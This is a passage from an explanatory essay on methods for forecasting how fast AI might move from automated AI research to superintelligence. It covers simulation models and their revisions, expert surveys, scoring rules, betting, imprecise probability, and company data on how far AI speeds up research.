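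Weak evidence may also be enough for some decisions. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from advanced AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Citing research on economic growth models, they consider a runaway feedback loop plausible and conclude that people might have very little time to notice problems and react. A safety team can prepare for a plausible outcome without knowing whether its probability is 10% or 60%, but estimating that probability requires stronger evidence.

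### How much each new model has to help

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) try to avoid some of these problems by calculating only how much a slightly better AI model must add to research effort for the loop to sustain itself, rather than working out the whole relationship between labour, compute and progress.

The calculation measures AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. Past models suggest that gaining one point takes about 15% more training compute, and the calculation assumes that 15% more software efficiency would have the same effect. Dividing a threefold yearly gain in efficiency by a threefold yearly increase in research effort gives r = 1, so a 15% gain in efficiency takes 15% more research effort. Without extra people or chips, progress will therefore slow down unless each new point raises research effort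 by at least 15%.

The best figure Cunningham and colleagues could find for the actual increase comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. AI models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so each point raised productivity by roughly 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That is below the threshold, and the true figure is probably even lower because, as the paper points out, the engineers probably overestimated the benefit.

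This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of efficiency growth, including one of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. With that figure, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough. If the engineers were only twice as productive, each point added about 4%, which is below both thresholds. Research effort may also have begun to grow much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster without a matching rise in efficiency growth, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

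Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to rise, because recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did. An average can hide this rise. Engineers would also become four times as productive if each of the first eight points raised their productivity by 2% and each of the last eight raised it by about 17%. In that case, the later gains would already be above the 15% threshold.

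## Turning a model into a probability by simulation

A forecaster who has an equation but only rough ranges for its inputs can use Monte Carlo simulation to get a probability. She decides how likely each value within each range is. A computer then draws a value for each input at random, runs the model to see what kind of takeoff results, and repeats this thousands of times. If 3,000 runs out of 10,000 end in a hard takeoff, the simulated probability is 30%.

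Meteorologists do much the same when they rerun a forecast with slightly different starting values. In takeoff models, though, the ranges come mostly from the modeller's judgement, and nobody has been able to check the equations against a takeoff.

### A simulation by hand

Suppose that ten doublings of software efficiency separate the first fully automated AI research from superintelligence, that λ is 0.6, and that a takeoff is hard if it takes less than twelve months. Two inputs are uncertain. The returns to research, r, lie between 0.4 and 3.6, which is Davidson and Houlden's range, and the first doubling takes between half a month and eight months. Equal ratios are equally likely, so r has the same chance of falling between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6. Five draws might come out like this:

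| Run | r | First doubling | All ten doublings | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 1 month | 55 months | Soft |
| 2 | 1.56 | 3 months | 17 months | Soft |
| 3 | 0.86 | half a month | 7 months | Hard |
| 4 | 2.77 | 2 months | 8 months | Hard |
| 5 | 1.17 | 4 months | 31 months | Soft |

Two of the five simulated takeoffs are hard, which gives a probability of 40%. With thousands of runs, the figure settles at about 35%. The extra runs reduce random error, but they add no evidence about AI. If the forecaster had thought that the first doubling would take between two and 32 months, the same procedure would have given less than 5%, however many runs she did.

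The range for r matters too. The next table uses three centres: the lowest and highest central estimates from the published studies, 0.83 and 1.89, and Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. Each range runs from a third of its centre to three times its centre. The third column shows how often r comes out above 1, which makes the loop accelerate if compute is not a bottleneck. The last two columns allow a 20% chance that the model is wrong.

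| Centre | Range of r | r above 1 | If a wrong model means no acceleration | If a wrong model means acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.28–2.5 | 42% | 33% | 53% |
| 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 58% | 47% | 67% |
| 1.89 | 0.63–5.7 | 79% | 63% | 83% |

In the middle row, the model is right 80% of the time and then gives 58%, which contributes 47 percentage points. The other 20 points depend on what happens if the model is wrong. The forecaster has to use her own judgement to estimate both the 20% chance that the model is wrong and the odds in that case. Someone who accepted any of the three centres, and had no opinion about those odds, could defend any figure from 33% to 83%.

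Allowing for error matters most when a model gives a probability very close to 0 or 1. Roodman's model of world output gave a chance of one in 10^69 that growth never explodes. If there is a 20% chance that the model is wrong, and even odds of an explosion in that case, the chance of no explosion becomes 10%.

### From Davidson's model to Davidson and Houlden's

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) was the first large simulation of this kind. It starts from an estimate, based on the human brain, of the compute needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task. It then divides AI research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as training runs get bigger and software gets more efficient. This speeds up the research and brings the remaining tasks within reach sooner. A growth equation like Jones's converts research effort into better software.

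With the inputs Davidson chose, his model predicted full automation in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier. The AI Futures Project also notes that Davidson never claimed his model was a good guide to what happens after full automation, which is what determines whether takeoff is hard or soft.

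In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden simulate AI progress from the point when AI can do all AI research. The main inputs are how much software progress speeds up at that point, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

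These odds are for years of progress, measured at the recent pace. Turning them into odds of a hard takeoff requires an assumption about how far superintelligence is beyond the first automated researcher, which the simulation doesn't estimate. The chance of a hard takeoff is about 60% if that distance is three years of progress, and about 20% if it is ten.

The limits of software were the most speculative input. Davidson interviewed people about how far AI might exceed the efficiency of the brain, then asked others to review the results. In a later discussion, he agreed it was "totally fair" to say that the real uncertainty was much wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

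### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the simulation behind the scenario's last stage. It divides takeoff into three steps and estimates, for each step, how long people would need to complete it without AI's help or any increase in training compute, and how much AI would speed up the work.

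| AI at the start of the step | Time for people alone (median and 80% range) | Speed-up from this AI | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5–10) | 5 times | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years (2.3–380) | 25 times | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 times | 2 months |

Superintelligence would speed up research by a factor of 2,000. The median estimate for the whole takeoff was about a year. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100, which covered nearly every view in the debate.

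The 19 years in the second row come from a short calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that about ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, would have gone into AI by the time it matched a typical researcher at a leading company. They thought people would need another five years to get from there to the superhuman researcher, which multiplies the total by 1.5. They define the next gap as twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34. Most of the range in the table comes from the five-year guess. If the guess were one year, the 19 years would fall to 2.3, and if it were twenty-five, they would rise to nearly 400.

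The speed-ups were guesses too. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways fast, cheap coding could help, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs or giving all the chips to the most promising team for a while. They estimated a factor for each and multiplied the factors to get 5.8, which they lowered to 5. The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for the superhuman researcher. They thought this was too high, and used two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. These relied on small surveys, including an informal poll of six AI safety researchers and a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

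Rejecting 417 was sensible but had large consequences. Research that would take humans nineteen years takes nine months at 25 times the human pace and 17 days at 417 times. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to do without it.

### A revision of three to five years

That month the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the whole path from the present to superintelligence. It first predicts when AI will automate coding, by extending the trend in METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks AI can complete, where a task's length is the time it takes a person. It then predicts when AI will match the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and finally how fast AI will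 improve after that.

With Lifland's inputs, 26% of the runs went from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and 43% in less than three years. His own odds are 30% and 60%. He added the extra 4 and 17 percentage points to the simulation's results mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

The new model also moved the median date for full automation of coding by about three to five years, from 2027 or 2028 to the early 2030s. For the five-year version of the shift, the AI Futures Project gives this breakdown:

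- About two years came from a smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research by mistake, and a bug had exaggerated the help that researchers would get from early AI systems.
- About one year came from counting the compute that experiments need, which the old model ignored.
- Another year came from lower projections of compute and staff.
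- The last year came from new estimates of other inputs. Slower progress than expected on METR's coding tasks accounted for 0.6 of it.

The AI Futures Project says that improvements to its modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a simulation's output as a measure of uncertainty. The old simulation varied its inputs, but every run left out diminishing returns, so more runs could not have exposed the mistake. The revised model gave only a 9% chance that the superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date, which suggests that the old forecast was not robust to corrections in a few assumptions.

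The forecast of takeoff changed as much as the date. With the old model's median inputs, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only improvements in research taste drive the speed-up. Most of the difference came from a new method of estimating how quickly AI's research taste improves. Doublings still got faster in 38% of the new model's runs, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the old model. Takeoff in the new model can also be quick without this acceleration, because the company can keep adding chips.

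Kokotajlo drew a similar conclusion. He wrote that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more, at that stage, than evidence about the inputs.

### The 2026 updates

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) corrected another omission. The simulated company had benefited from each software improvement without taking time to train a new model with it. Adding this training time, which is part of what Ord calls the generation time, made very fast takeoffs less likely.

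The August update also added two ways of estimating when AI will automate coding. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that these gave him nearly the same date as METR's coding tasks, and he became slightly more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three himself. The update acknowledges that its authors might have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

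Brendan Halstead, who was making his first forecast with the model, allowed directly for its errors. Because real research might have delays that the model leaves out, he gave each run a 25% chance of having a minimum takeoff length of six months. To allow for the automation of chip production, he gave each run an equal chance of a maximum length of two years, five years or ten years, or no maximum. These adjustments are crude and their numbers are guesses, but a reader can see how much of the forecast depends on his doubts about the model.

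In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted this as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

They kept the model and discarded the runs that didn't match. In the remaining runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required the runs to match an estimate for May 2026, the median became later, because the speed-up had grown less steeply than in most of the runs that matched only the November estimate. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters concluded that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless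 companies or governments deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

Discarding runs is a legitimate way to learn from evidence if the model is right. But when fewer than 40 runs in every 1,000 come close to what happened, it is reasonable to suspect the model. Suppose a forecaster had thought that the model had a 20% chance of being wrong, and that a speed-up this large had a 30% chance of occurring if it was wrong. Out of 1,000 imagined cases, the model is wrong in 200, and the speed-up occurs in 60 of these. The model is right in the other 800, and the speed-up occurs in 32 of these. After seeing the speed-up, she should put the chance that the model is wrong at 60 out of 92, or about 65%. Lifland and his co-authors looked for the mistake in the model's inputs and structure, but reached no strong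 conclusions.

### Criticisms of the models

The AI Futures Model treats the step from a superhuman researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything as one more stage of AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that people who expect slower progress dispute this step, because they think it will require data from other fields, which AI can't collect by doing AI research. METR measured only the speed of AI research, so its report can't support the model's account of that step. This is a strong objection to using the November forecast as evidence of a hard takeoff, though it doesn't show that the step will be slow.

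A variant of the model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) shows how much can depend on this kind of assumption. It splits research taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold up in a large one, which AI can practise because the large experiment gives a clear answer. The second is judging whether a better score reflects something of real value, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve at the speed the AI Futures Project assumes, AI matches top experts in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that speed, the date moves to February 2029.

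Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes the data that forecasters extrapolate. He argues that task lengths estimated from benchmarks are over thirty times as long as those AI handles reliably in real work at OpenAI and Google. This criticism applies more strongly to the original model, which relied on METR's coding tasks alone, than to the August version, which gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

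The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can dramatically change when things happen. A modest error in an input can therefore shift the predicted dates by years.

### The case for an explicit model

The AI Futures Project says that many of its model's inputs are intuitive guesses, and it doesn't ask anyone to trust the model completely. It argues that forecasters who don't use a model still make guesses and combine them, but in their heads, where nobody else can inspect them. With a published model, a reader who disagrees about one input can change it and see whether the answer changes. The forecasters also learn which arguments matter most. The model's history gives this some support. Writing down the equations let its creators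 discover that they had left out diminishing returns, a mistake that might have gone unnoticed for years in somebody's intuition.

Publishing detailed forecasts also lets people grade them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. This is a respectable result for a forecast of such rapid change, but it covers only the years before the scenario's takeoff, so it can't test the part of the simulation that compresses more than a century of human research into about a year.

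The AI Futures Project's best guess is that extending quantitative trends has a better record than intuition alone. Its own experience supports this less clearly. In 2025 its old model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland distrusted the model and chose 2030. In December 2025 he was glad he had, because 2030 then looked closer to the truth. Eleven months later he expected the superhuman researcher, a more advanced system, to arrive in 2027. If that forecast is right, the old model was closer than his 2030 forecast, even though it contained a bug and left out diminishing returns.

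Kokotajlo called the new model the best available account of an intelligence explosion, but he trusted it less to predict the speed of takeoff than to predict dates. He didn't trust it much for dates either, but used it because he trusted no other single method more.

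## Asking experts and forecasters for their odds

The inputs to a takeoff simulation come largely from people's judgement, so a forecaster could skip the simulation and ask people for the odds directly. Researchers have run such surveys since at least 2012, and some well-known forecasters have published their own odds.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups to assume that a machine would someday do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that machine's arrival, and within thirty. The median answers from 170 people were 10% and 75%.

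The groups gave quite different answers. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a human's, gave medians of 15% and 90%, while the most-cited AI researchers gave 5% and 50%. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, partly because 65% of those invited took part, compared with 29% of the most-cited researchers. The overall median therefore depended a good deal on who replied.

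AI Impacts and its collaborators put similar questions in 2016 to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The survey set a higher bar for human-level AI, which had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all of the questions, and a larger survey in 2023, first published in 2024, drew 2,778 replies from authors at six conferences and journals. These are the results for the two years after human-level AI:

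| Survey | What might happen within two years | Median chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI becomes vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% |
| 2016 | Global technological improvement speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% |
| 2023 | Global technological improvement speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% |

The 10% from 2016 and the 20% from 2023 are answers to different questions, so they don't show that researchers doubled their odds of a fast takeoff. The median for faster technological progress didn't change between the two surveys. Researchers disagreed a lot on that question, and in 2016 the middle half of their answers ranged from 5% to 50%.

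Another question asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. In 2023 slightly more than half of those who answered gave this at least an "about even chance". The longer period and the word "could" may help explain why these odds seem so much higher than 20%. Each participant saw just one of the three questions, so nobody had to make the answers consistent.

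None of these figures is the probability of a hard takeoff measured from fully automated AI research to superintelligence. The survey measures time from the point when machines can do every task better than people, including surgery and plumbing. A takeoff that began with automated research might be over by then. The questions also assume that human-level AI will exist, so they leave out some ways there could be no singularity.

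When there are three outcomes, the median probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose one expert gives 80% to hard takeoff, another to soft takeoff and a third to no singularity, and each gives 10% to each of the other two outcomes. The median for every outcome is 10%, so the three medians add up to 30%. Averages would add up to 100%, but one person with extreme views can move an average a long way.

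### Who answers, and what they are answering

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys doubt that the answers reflect much thought. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that most respondents were probably not "performing a careful risk analysis". A researcher who had ignored an invitation to take part suspected that the survey attracted junior people and those eager to make their voices heard. They were mainly criticizing a question about human extinction, but the complaint applies at least as well to takeoff, which few machine-learning researchers study.

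The effects of wording are easier to demonstrate. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and the 774 answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. The second date is 69 years later, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation.

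Sarma and colleagues explain the later date for full automation of labour by saying that it requires economic deployment as well as ability. That can't be right, because respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both cases. More probably, people think of different examples when asked about "every task" and "every occupation". Sarma and colleagues also report that, even for a single definition, the framing of the question can move the date by ten to fifteen years. Half of the respondents gave a probability for a fixed year and half gave a year for a fixed probability, and answers of the first kind tend to imply later dates.

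Newer surveys measure people's worry more than the odds of takeoff. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could reasonably favour that whether they put the odds of a hard takeoff at 5% or 90%. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence to follow closely. That concerns speed, but the respondents were not AI researchers, and "closely" could mean months or years.

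The people closest to the evidence have been cautious about giving odds. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warned of "a real risk" that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it, but gave no probability. It said that it was hard to predict exactly how much automated research would speed up progress.

### Individual forecasters

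In 2021, Christiano put the probability of a hard takeoff at about 30%. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed development down. The two numbers are nearly the same, but the second is about when superintelligence would arrive rather than how fast takeoff would be.

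AI companies had not fully automated their research by November 2026, so if superintelligence arrives by November 2027, getting from full automation to superintelligence must take less than a year. On a twelve-month definition, Christiano's forecast implies at least a one in three chance of a hard takeoff if nobody slows down. His full odds must be higher, unless he thinks that a takeoff that starts later is certain to be slow. We can't tell whether his odds have risen since 2021, because he was then using his test based on world output.

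Later that month Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, questioned Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind and one of the economists who estimated the returns to research in computer chess. In Patel's summary, Erdil puts about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, on an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In the conversation, Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years, a deadline nearly a year later than the summary's. He also meant a narrower event, an explosion with a fixed stock of chips that might bring ten years of progress in six months.

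These forecasts combine speed with a date, so we can't get Erdil's overall odds of a hard takeoff from his 20%. Even if there is no explosion before 2029, as he expects, there could still be one in 2041, and his median date for full automation is 2040. The other 80% therefore includes late hard takeoffs as well as soft takeoffs and futures with no singularity.

Kokotajlo explained his figure in two steps. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and more likely than not that progress would then accelerate a lot. If he gives automation a 75% chance by the end of 2028, the chance of a large enough acceleration following it must be above two-thirds for the product to exceed 50%. Someone who agreed with him about the acceleration but expected automation later could arrive at half his odds.

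| Forecaster | Forecast | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2021 | About 30% for a hard takeoff | Speed |
| Christiano, November 2026 | About a third for superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | Date |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Date |
| Erdil, November 2026 | About 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 | Both |
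| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Over 50% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 | Both |

Mowshowitz lists six kinds of event that people have in mind when they discuss AI "timelines", from the arrival of a particular ability to the point at which humans can no longer change course, and finally to everyone's death. All six are dates. The speed of takeoff is the time between two dates, but a forecaster can't find it by subtracting one median from another. Suppose that three histories are equally likely:

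| History | AI research fully automated | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2038 | 10 years |
| B | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| C | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |

The median date is 2030 for automation and 2038 for superintelligence, but the median takeoff lasts one year. If a survey asked only for the two dates, the eight-year gap would make respondents seem to expect a soft takeoff even if they thought it would probably be fast.

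Patel has described figures like these as odds for a bet rather than the output of a deep model. That seems fair, so when two forecasters disagree, there may be no calculation to check and no way to test their odds except to wait and see what happens.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers who check forecasts against events need a score that gives forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed one in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

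Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a hard takeoff is 30%. The table shows the penalty she should expect from different reports, using the squared difference and then the plain difference:

| She reports | Expected penalty, squared difference | Expected penalty, plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

She does best by reporting what she believes if the penalty uses squared differences, but by saying that a hard takeoff is impossible if it uses plain differences. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honesty always gives the best expected score. Brier's rule is proper because a forecaster who believes q and reports p expects a penalty of q(1−p)² + (1−q)p². The slope of this penalty in p is 2(p−q), so it is smallest when p equals q.

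A proper score removes a reason to lie, but a single event is still weak evidence of whose odds are better. Suppose that Kokotajlo's "over 50%" means 60%. If the explosion happens before 2029, he scores 0.16 and Erdil scores 0.64. If it doesn't, he scores 0.36 and Erdil scores 0.04. The evidence is weaker than these gaps suggest. An explosion is only three times as likely on Kokotajlo's odds as on Erdil's, so someone who had trusted both equally should then trust Kokotajlo's odds with 75% confidence. If there isn't one, that person should trust Erdil's odds with 67% confidence, because that outcome is only twice as likely on his odds as on Kokotajlo's.

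It would take eight or nine independent events of this kind, on average, to distinguish a probability of 20% from one of 60% with odds of twenty to one, but there will be at most one first takeoff.

### Bets that might not pay out

Betting gives people a reason to think before they answer, and a market's price combines the views of everyone who trades. If a contract pays a dollar when it rains and nothing otherwise, a price of 30 cents suggests about a 30% chance of rain. This works because a dollar is worth about the same whether or not it rains.

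A hard takeoff might kill the winner of a bet on it, or make money far less useful by making most goods almost free. A trader might put the chance of a hard takeoff at 40% and think a dollar would be half as useful to her afterwards. A contract that pays a dollar after a hard takeoff is then worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20, to her. A dollar she keeps is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.80, because she will have it whether or not the takeoff happens. She should therefore pay no more than 0.20 / 0.80 of a dollar, or 25 cents, for the contract. If she expected to die in the takeoff, she should pay nothing, however likely she thought it was.

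One way around this is to pay the pessimist first, so that he can spend the money while the world still exists. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. But this bet is also a loan. Doubling the money over thirteen years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and a person who needed cash might accept those terms without expecting any disaster. To get a probability from such a bet, we would have to know the interest rate at which each side would otherwise borrow or lend, and how likely each thought the other was to pay.

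### Nearer milestones

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems by asking many questions that resolve within months or a few years, such as how well AI will do on a particular test by a particular date. Sarma and colleagues recommend more tournaments of this kind. Their April 2026 review, drafted mostly by large language models, lists what the field still lacks: resolved forecasts, tests that AI doesn't quickly max out, an up-to-date view of what the newest systems can do, and independent checks on influential models. Leading tests often become too easy within two years of release, so a question about one of them may stop being informative before it resolves.

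In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on questions about politics and economics. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters despite their good records in other fields.

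But the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the questions that had resolved and their beliefs about long-term risks. Both optimists and pessimists could be good at short-term forecasts, so it is hard to say whose view of a later and stranger event we should adopt.

Milestones are also not fully independent. If AI progress as a whole is faster than expected, forecasters' dates will be too late for mathematics, coding and science all at once, so fifty questions may provide little more evidence than five. Surveys, markets and models are not fully independent either, because the people who answer surveys read about the models, and traders read both. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the recent move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because all three show it.

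Even grading a forecast involves choices about how to weight its predictions. When Lifland and Kokotajlo first compared events with the AI 2027 scenario, they found progress at between 58% and 66% of the predicted speed if they gave each category of prediction equal weight. If they gave each prediction equal weight instead, the average was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figures and explained why, but other people could choose the figures that best support their own view of the scenario.

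The most useful milestones for takeoff are those that are more likely under one hypothesis than another. A forecaster who expects a hard takeoff and one who expects a soft takeoff might both predict that AI will score 90% on a coding test next year, so the result would not favour either hypothesis. They should disagree more about how much AI will speed up AI research. Sarma and colleagues call this the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains, and suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions if AI comes to automate more than half of AI research.

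### A range instead of a number

A forecaster may find the evidence too thin for any single figure and say that the chance of a hard takeoff is somewhere from 10% to 60%. Philosophers call this imprecise probability. The range is not an error bar around a true value. It means that the evidence permits every set of odds within it and gives her no reason to prefer one. Applied to betting, she would buy a contract that pays a dollar after a hard takeoff for less than 10 cents and sell it for more than 60. Between those prices she could decline to trade. (This assumes that a dollar keeps its value.)

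When new evidence arrives, she updates every figure in the range. If the evidence is three times as likely before a hard takeoff as otherwise, 10% becomes 25% and 60% becomes 82%. Her range moves up but also widens slightly. Evidence a hundred times as likely before a hard takeoff would move the ends to 92% and 99%, so with strong enough evidence her starting point would hardly matter. Reporting the range lets other people see that the evidence so far is not that strong.

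Bayesians, who hold that a rational person has a single probability for each event, reply that people need one to make decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* helps show why. Its experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity about five times as high in a world of rapid AI progress as in a world of slow progress. Suppose the same ratio applies to takeoff, with a risk of 5% after a hard takeoff and 1% otherwise. If the chance of a hard takeoff is between 10% and 60%, the overall risk is then between 1.4% and 3.4%.

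If a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 1%, it is worth buying at every figure in the range, so nobody needs to choose one. If it is worth its cost only when the risk exceeds 2%, the decision depends on whether the chance of a hard takeoff is above 25%. A government must then either buy the safeguard or not, and either choice looks like a bet on whether the chance is above or below 25%. A defender of ranges can answer that the choice shows only how the government acted. The government might buy the safeguard to guard against the worst case the evidence allows, without believing that the worst case is the most accurate.

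The philosopher Adam Elga made a sharper objection in 2010. Suppose our forecaster's range were wider, from 10% to 80%, and someone offered her two bets, one straight after the other. The first loses $10 if there is a hard takeoff and wins $15 if there isn't. The second wins $15 if there is and loses $10 if there isn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But she could consider it permissible to refuse each bet, and so refuse both, because the first has an expected loss of $5 at 80% and the second has an expected loss of $7.50 at 10%. A person with any single probability would accept at least one of them.

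She can avoid this by deciding about the two bets together, and most defenders of imprecise probability would tell her to. Elga's argument shows that a range needs some extra rule about how to act over time, but not which number she should adopt instead. The midpoint of 10% and 60% is 35%, but needing to decide doesn't improve her evidence, which still doesn't rule out 15% or 55%.

A Bayesian can also show that her evidence is thin by saying how easily her probability would change. Two people might both say 30%, but one might move to 70% after a single surprising report from an AI company while the other barely changed. Few of the surveys have asked forecasters what would change their minds, and by how much, although the answers would reveal more than their odds alone.

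Even a wide gap between two people's odds may not change what they would do. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between 20% and more than 50% was not huge, and that the world needed a plan at either figure.

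## Measuring the feedback loop inside AI companies

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to release data on how much AI helps them build better AI. Some figures measure the share of research tasks AI can finish, some measure how much faster researchers work with its help, and some measure how fast the models are improving. These measures are easy to confuse. AI could finish half of all research tasks but barely change the pace of progress if the other half were the bottleneck.

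### Tasks that AI can finish

An AI agent works through a task by itself, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the errors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by people in the company's research organisation. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people.

OpenAI also had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, because hours of effort don't measure the quality of the work. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to intervene at least once.

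Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents finished without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026). Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

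These percentages depend on which tasks researchers give to agents. If researchers stopped delegating tasks that agents usually fail, the success rate would rise without any improvement in AI. But OpenAI's researchers delegated longer and more demanding work over time, so the improvement is probably real. Success rates can also overstate how useful the work is. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

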